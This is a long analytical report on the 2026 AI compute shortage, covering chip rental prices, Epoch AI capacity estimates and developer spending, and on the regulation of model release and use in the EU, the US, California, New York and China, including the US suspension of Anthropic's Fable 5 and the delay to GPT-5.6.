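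Developers can also save compute by using a smaller model to answer questions. ChatGPT's Auto mode selects whether to use a model that spends longer reasoning, and Anthropic made Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, its default. Heim compares the way people use the largest models to asking Einstein how to open a bottle of wine, so many users probably lose little when a smaller model answers.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million weekly developers. A compute shortage should affect compute-heavy products such as Sora first, but OpenAI might have closed Sora anyway if it earned too little.

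Anthropic was hit harder because it had less compute and grew faster. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will come, and hardly any company would have planned for revenue to triple in three months. *The Compute Crunch*, by saanyaojha, describes a leaked April memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep". The officer had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's actions suggest that it had bought too little. It signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google, and agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 from Elon Musk's xAI and the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre, which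 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rent is up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

In the second half of the year, scarcity showed most clearly in the market for renting chips. Meanwhile, the prices that developers charge for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, were falling. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% from late August to late November, while the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 48%, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). If each chip produced as many tokens as before, a developer paying the new rent and charging the new token price would have earned about a third as much per dollar of rent.

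Phillips concludes that AI companies are selling at a growing loss. That may be too pessimistic for Anthropic, because it has long contracts and probably pays less than the going rate for many of its chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share-sale filing as showing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand, so Anthropic could afford to keep its prices low for some time while chips were scarce. Usage limits may also have remained even as tokens got cheaper, because those limits apply mainly to monthly subscriptions.

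### What it costs to rent a chip

Some indices of chip rental prices record actual deals and others record advertised prices, so comparing them takes some care. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both kinds of price for the H100 in mid-October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers the newer Blackwell generation.

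| Date | Chip | Price per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | About $3 | One-year rental |
| 2024 | H100 | Low $2s | One-year rental |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Index of deals with specialised AI clouds |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |
| Late November 2026 | H200 | $6.53 | Going market rate |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied price |
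| 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied price |

Whether an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, as CNAS observes, therefore depends on the measure. The October deals cost more than rentals in 2024 but slightly less than those in 2023, and only the advertised price was higher than both. Still, a chip more than three years old would normally have lost much of its value. The H200 figure also shows how far the measures can differ. Epoch AI counts the H200 as equal to the H100 in computing power, and the H200's extra memory seems unlikely to explain a rental price more than twice as high.

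Changes within one index are more reliable. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia makes for AI, rose about 30% in 2026 up to May, and thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Prices rose more steeply from late August, then fell. In the firm Ornn's index of rental deals, the price of the B300 fell 24% from mid-October to late November. From early to late November, the H200 fell 16% and the B200 about 9%, but EconoTimes recorded a 4.7% rise for the B200 in the last week of the month.

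SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut the rent it charges for small groups of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, equal to about 4% of the compute it had at the end of 2025. SpaceX offered those chips to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that the market appears to have "a sudden overhang of supply".

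Parekh gives two reasons for the change. New American rules were likely to shift chips from data centres in Southeast Asia to customers in the United States, and many new chips were due in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. This is consistent with TSMC's statements that wafers are short, because a wafer made in November does not become part of a working server until months later. Rents can fall in the meantime if customers expect more supply or have rented too much. Renting a B200 still cost much more than in August, so the shadow price of compute had fallen from its peak but was still far above zero.

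The difference in price between short and long contracts also suggests that renters regard the shortage as temporary. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares customers' annual payments per megawatt of AI data centre capacity. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, and five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Part of the gap may exist because companies signed some of the long contracts before rents rose. The rest is the extra amount customers will pay to have compute immediately without committing to rent it in 2030.

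### Who uses the world's AI compute

The largest developers used less of the world's AI compute than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rented the same mix of chips as Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type of chip needs. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, including their servers and networking. It can run only about 480 of the newer GB200s, but each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the same megawatt provides 1,210 H100-equivalents. This is why OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year while its power capacity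 tripled.

The method puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI checked this against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which would have paid for 1.64 million at plausible rental prices.

The number of chips running worldwide is less certain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and OpenAI had about 11% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

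Epoch AI also concluded that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total. Its September estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. These add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of a total of 16 million but 51% of a total of 12 million. The five developers' share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be below half, although a longer delay would also somewhat lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Those two estimates are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips to choose what people see in their feeds and advertisements, and Google rents many to other firms.

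### When the largest developers run out of room

Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems, open models and the products of smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry for as long as they can bid some of it away. Epoch AI illustrates how long that might last by giving the two companies a combined 20% of the world's compute and letting theirs quadruple every year while the total triples. After $t$ years, their share is

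$$s_t = 0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which gives 36% after two years and 84% after five. They would have everything after about five and a half. The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If the world's installed compute grew only at the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for chip sales, the two companies would run out of room in less than three and a half years.

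By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer growing at the same speed. Anthropic was spending close to $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and its spending was increasing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Spending grows faster than the amount of compute when rental prices are rising. Most of the compute that the two companies don't use is under long contracts with other customers, so it would be expensive to obtain even before it ran out.

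Once the leading developers have outbid other buyers for all the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling it every year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, as a possible starting point for 2027. Two doublings would bring spending to nearly 4%. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

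Development would continue after that point, because even constant spending adds chips every year, newer chips are faster, and researchers can still train better models with a fixed amount of compute. But the quadrupling would end, and the limits on wafers, memory and power would directly constrain the best-funded developers, who now shift part of the shortage onto others by outbidding them.

### Whether efficiency relieves the shortage

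Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At that rate, software improvements might end a compute shortage well before any new fab could.

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the test is to compare growth in the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce with growth in the number people want. For the supply side, it imagines Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, running on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The chips sit in racks of 72, and each rack answers many users at once. If every user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, a rack serving $B$ users needs roughly

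$$t(B) = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

to answer them all. The first term is the time for calculations, and the second is the time for moving data in and out of memory. Most of the 869 milliseconds goes on reading the model itself from memory for each new token, and this takes the same time whether one person is waiting or several hundred. Extra users are therefore cheap until there are about 870 of them. Beyond that point the rack produces no more tokens per second, and each new user makes everyone else wait longer. A developer whose racks are full in the afternoon and half empty at night has good reason to tighten its limits only at peak hours.

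Real racks are slower than the formula implies. Epoch AI calibrated the formula against 111 test runs and estimates that a GB200 rack produces 400,000 tokens per second, and all the racks together 20 billion. With 128,000 tokens of input, closer to a long programming task, the total falls to 500 million tokens per second. The same chips can produce 40 times as much text for people asking short questions as for people running long agent tasks. These figures leave out older chips and chips designed by Google and Amazon, but they are also based on nobody using the racks for research.

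Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year. The evidence on demand is weaker, but Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year. If demand and capacity continued to grow at these rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple every year.

That comparison is less alarming than it looks, because the tenfold figure counts tokens that providers actually delivered, so supply must have kept up. Some of the increase may have come from chips that were idle at first, but smaller and more efficient models probably account for much of the rest, as Epoch AI suggests. Efficiency has therefore eased the shortage considerably for any given task, but the shortage continues because users move on to newer models and longer tasks as soon as the old ones become cheap. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive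 and be used mainly for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users get smaller models that soon match today's best.

By late 2026 some evidence pointed the other way. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Phillips that firms could now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model, and that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending fastest. Usage was still rising, and the slower spending partly reflects the price war, so it doesn't prove that these firms needed less compute. But if they were moving to smaller models, efficiency was catching up with demand in at least one part of the market, which may have contributed to the fall in rents.

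### Smaller firms and universities

Small companies feel a shortage first because they buy late and in small amounts. In April 2026 AI companies were bidding against each other for chips, and The Information noted that compute costs could quickly use up a start-up's profits. Until November, SpaceX charged small renters $15 an hour or more for chips that cost Anthropic and Google about $10 to $12. Young firms also have trouble getting the low rates of a five-year contract because they may not survive that long.

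Some start-ups tried to protect themselves from the shortage by committing to more servers than they turned out to need. Several are now quietly trying to rent out the excess, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Such commitments exaggerate demand in the same way as duplicate chip orders.

A firm that only builds products on other companies' models is in a better position. It pays for tokens rather than chips, so it gained from the price war, but its service still depends on the model developer's limits and outages.

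University researchers can also gain from cheap tokens if their work only requires using a model. Those who train models or run their own experiments have to pay for chips out of grants, which don't grow when chip rents rise. If rents rise 30%, the same grant buys 23% fewer hours of computing. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, a $100,000 grant would pay for about 36,500 hours on one H100. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do that much computing in about 75 seconds. Most of that gap would remain if chips were plentiful, because it comes from the difference in budgets.

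## Rules on developing and releasing models

A developer with enough chips to train and serve a model still has to follow the law when it releases one. By late 2026 the European Union, California and China had rules in force for the most capable models, and New York's were about to start. Most of these rules require tests and documents but let the developer choose the launch date, although China's require official consent. The United States has no federal statute on releasing models, yet its government delayed one major launch in June 2026 and reversed another.

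### What developers must do

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the largest models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the largest models also evaluations, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Duties in force since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
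| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
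| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services for the mainland public that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since 15 August 2023 |

The EU and California both use training compute to pick out the largest models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is $10^{26}$. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice, so reaching the European threshold takes

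$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

or about seven million hours on one chip. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost $19 million. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in about four hours. The thresholds therefore don't limit how much compute a frontier developer uses. They only determine which companies have to do the extra work.

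A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so. It can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance another way. These duties do not require a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can later fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

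California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in late 2026. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. A federal law could still override both state laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

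China's system comes much closer to a licence. A company files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which checks the application and passes it to the national office. Under the technical document that guided filings from 2024, the company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable to reviewers, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions. It also had to answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a company couldn't pass with a model that refused everything. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

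Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, partly because China's rules were still being written. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them in that year, so the filing system was not keeping the market closed. The Cyberspace Administration doesn't publish waiting times, and there is no good estimate of the average delay. The rules exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public, so they affect release much more than development.

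### What compliance costs a large developer

No developer publishes what it spends on complying with these rules. The EU's cost study for the AI Act dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models. The best one can do is assume deliberately high costs and see whether they would matter.

If a developer employed 200 people full-time on compliance at $500,000 each, and spent another $100 million a year on outside testers and compute for evaluations, compliance would cost it $200 million a year. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in late 2026, so compliance would add 0.5% to that. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would add 5%, which would be a real expense but would hardly affect the plans of companies whose compute bills triple or quadruple every year.

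Companies would do much of this work without any law. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, government institutes, private firms and its own staff spent weeks attacking the model's safeguards, for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. A legal duty to test adds the cost of any testing beyond what companies would do anyway, and nobody outside the companies knows how much that is.

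Delaying a model's release could easily cost more than the paperwork. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was taking in about $580 million a week. If a new model raised revenue by a tenth, each week of delay would cost $58 million in lost sales, and four weeks would cost more than the assumed annual compliance budget. So a rule matters to a large developer mainly if it delays the launch. The documentation duties in Europe and California probably don't, because staff can write the reports during testing.

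Compliance would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Twenty compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold. California exempts developers below that threshold from most of the duties, and the EU's heaviest duties don't apply to models under its compute threshold.

### The American interventions of 2026

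In April, Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected institutions so that they could prepare for its general release, according to Tom's Hardware. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The White House then drafted an order on early government access to such models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Some in the industry pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order allowed up to 30.

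On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model before the public does, so a developer that used the full 30 days could launch publicly well over 30 days after giving the government access. The order states that its section on these measures does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance before release. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS interpreted the order at the time as a victory for those who want AI to move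 fast.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, a week later. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when it happens in the United States, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

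The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. It argued that if every model with such a narrow weakness were recalled, almost all new launches would stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. This account comes from a company with a stake in the dispute, and the government has not published the evidence. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

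In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

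While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a leaked memo reported by The Decoder. About 20 approved companies got the model on 26 June. Commerce Department experts tested it further, OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer their questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman had said OpenAI planned an open launch on 26 June, so the request delayed general access by 13 days.

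### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August. It briefed a handful of companies on the framework but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

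In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models, because it sets the standard a model must meet, decides who may have it early and decides when everyone else may. In Conner's account, no single step created the system. The export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what the government could do to them, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been justified, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Conner worries that secret and unwritten terms would let an administration favour one company over another or demand changes to what a model will tell its users, but presents these as possibilities and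 gives no evidence that either has happened.

People with quite different politics have given the same description. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The government denies that companies need its permission to release models. After reports that it had cleared GPT-5.6, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed to the order's wording, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also reads the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Just Security adds that a permit system would need authority from a statute, so the president could not have created one by order alone, and courts would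 quickly block an attempt to do so.

The government is right about the order, but its denial is inconsistent with the Commerce Department's action. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the two models or show them to foreigners. The United States had therefore required a licence for 18 days, under a law written for other purposes.

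GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But The Information reported that Altman told staff that going along with the request was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible. This suggests that OpenAI expected a refusal to delay the release further. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware said the US government had cautioned the company against launching without approval. Voluntary or not, the arrangement delayed the launch, and in that sense it was a binding constraint for those 13 days.

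It is unclear how much the framework constrains developers now. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a phrase it doesn't clearly define. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download therefore fall outside it. Semafor found companies worried that firms left out of the briefings wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain records of the framework. While the terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell how many of the 30 days the government normally uses, or whether those days overlap with tests the developer would run anyway.

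Both interruptions were short and partial for users. Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models or on a rival's, so they lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model, for less than three weeks. Limited compute also restricted the launch. According to i-SCOOP, Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. Neither the ban nor the capacity limit had an end date when it was announced, though the ban lasted only 18 days.

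### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products launched in the EU months after they first launched elsewhere. Each delay below is the time from the first public launch anywhere to the first in an EU country.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | What the company or regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 16 weeks | Privacy law |
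| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 44 weeks | No particular law |
| Meta AI assistant | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 77 weeks | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 22 weeks | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 12 weeks | No particular law |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | 15 September 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 13 weeks | Competition law |

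Meta has also withheld some models from EU companies entirely. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images, released in September 2024, excluded companies based in the EU, and the Llama 4 licence kept the exclusion in 2025. Europeans could still use products that other firms built with these models.

The AI Act is a poor explanation for most of these cases. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after every delay in the table except the last, and Bard and Claude both reached Europe before the Act became law. If companies had held back in expectation of the Act, one would expect launches to get slower once the duties applied, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began.

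There is a stronger case that privacy law has limited the spread of AI systems. Ireland's data protection authority said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it the assessment it needed on Bard, and Google postponed the EU launch. A year later the same authority asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta also withheld its image models from the EU, citing uncertainty about privacy law. Yet Britain had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, and Google launched Bard there on the first day. The difference seems to come more from how regulators applied the law and how far companies trusted them than from the text of the law.

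Meta's long delay was partly its own choice. In June 2024 it said it would not launch an assistant trained without local data because it would give Europeans a second-rate experience. Nine months later it launched a version in Europe built without European users' data. The dispute with the Irish regulator stopped Meta from offering the product it wanted, but Meta could probably have released a more modest one earlier.

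Apple delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that obliges the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. That law covered the iPhone but not the Mac, whereas privacy law and the AI Act treat the two alike. European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence in American English from the first day, while iPhone owners had to wait five months. This difference points clearly to competition law, although it doesn't show whether compliance was difficult or Apple was putting pressure on the EU. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called Apple's decision an open declaration that the features were another way of disabling competition. Many European iPhone owners would have waited anyway for a version they could use comfortably, because Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that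 brought the features to their phones.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was subject to the Digital Markets Act. Sora's first release left out Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU, so a law specific to the EU is less likely to have been the cause. OpenAI was also so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new Sora accounts within hours of launch. Offering Sora to another 450 million people that week would have gained the company little. Claude may have been a similar case, since Anthropic was still a small company in 2023, but Anthropic never gave a full explanation.

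### Effects on development and release

There is little sign that any of these rules has slowed frontier development. Complying with the European and American duties costs a large developer very little compared with what it spends on compute, and China's filing rules do not apply to research. The clearest exception is the American directive of 12 June, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models. Researchers who rely on such models to write code would have worked more slowly, but only for 18 days, and no one has measured the effect.

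Rules and officials have delayed the release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, and of some consumer products in Europe and the first chatbots in China by several months. Most of the European delays came from privacy and competition law, along with commercial choices. The law written specifically for AI has so far delayed very little.

A fixed wait before each launch also does less harm than it might seem to. If every frontier model reached the public 30 days late, users would always be a month behind, but models would keep improving at the same rate. The delay would grow only if developers needed feedback or revenue from one model to build the next, or if the government took longer over each new model than over the last. The June order caps its window at 30 days. The export controls had no time limit, and in his letter Lutnick reserves the right to use them again.

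## Rules on using AI and what they cost

Rules on releasing models affect a small number of developers, whereas rules on using AI can apply to any employer, bank or hospital. Some of these rules on use only add work, but others, such as those for medical devices and driverless cars, prohibit use until an official approves it.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk uses

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider and has most of the duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must manage risks throughout the tool's life, use relevant and representative training data, write technical documentation and make sure the tool keeps logs. The tool must also be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* also lists a quality management system among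 the provider's duties, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring products. Most of the disagreement about what the Act costs comes from this requirement.

The supermarket chain is a deployer, so it has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent staff in charge of the tool, keep its logs and tell workers and applicants about it. A bank that scores borrowers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts using its tool.

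Neither company needs an official's permission. Most providers of tools for the listed uses check their own compliance and sign a declaration, so these duties mostly raise costs rather than limit how many tools can be supplied.

| Rule in the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring and on reading workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
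| Transparency, for example telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that postponed the duties, passed the European Parliament by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

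The EU was not ready for its deadline. A provider that follows official technical standards can presume it complies with the Act, but those standards did not yet exist. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Union acknowledges that delays with standards and national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected".

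The Omnibus also lightened some duties. It removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and let the Commission remove overlaps with other product laws (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). An AI system in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance and its failure would endanger nobody. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. White & Case also tell clients that the later dates do not materially reduce the work.

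### Duties that are not yet in force

Up to December 2026, the high-risk duties could have slowed adoption only because people expected them to apply later. For example, a firm that launches a hiring tool at the end of 2026 and hopes to sell it for five years would face the duties for about four of those years.

Expecting these duties could also lead some providers to launch sooner. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to start selling it before December 2027. The exemption is probably less useful for AI than for most products, because developers keep replacing the underlying models.

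Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, asked more than a thousand American managers about their plans for AI after showing some of them, chosen at random, information about possible regulation. Managers who saw the information generally intended to use AI in fewer ways and gave more weight to safety and ethics. Because the assignment was random, the information probably caused the difference. But the managers did not have to act on their answers, and a rule they had read about a minute earlier probably influenced them more than it would in a real budget meeting.

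Firms that expect a rule to be expensive will probably also look for ways round it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists legal ways to do this. For example, a provider could add a human reviewer at the end of an automated process and argue that the tool only gives advice, even though people tend to follow such advice. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms doing this and relied mostly on examples from other industries. That may mean the duties were not yet having much effect, or that it was too early for an effect to show.

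### Why the cost estimates differ

The best-known figures come from a study that the Commission ordered before it proposed the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated what a company would have to spend to meet each of five requirements.

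| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, but it is a yearly cost, while development is a one-off. If the full amount recurred for five years, it would come to €146,000, or 86% of what the system cost to develop. However, companies would do some of this work without any law, since they don't want to sell inaccurate products, and they get faster with practice. Renda and colleagues expected these two effects to lower the cost by about 36% by 2025, to €18,700 a year.

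In a separate estimate, a company that has to create a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

Later in 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, published much larger estimates. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute where Renda led the original study, objected to both figures. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says Mueller probably reached €31 billion by applying the 17% to all European investment in AI, although the original study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. If so, applying the 17% to a tenth of that investment gives €3.1 billion, and subtracting the 36% leaves about €2 billion.

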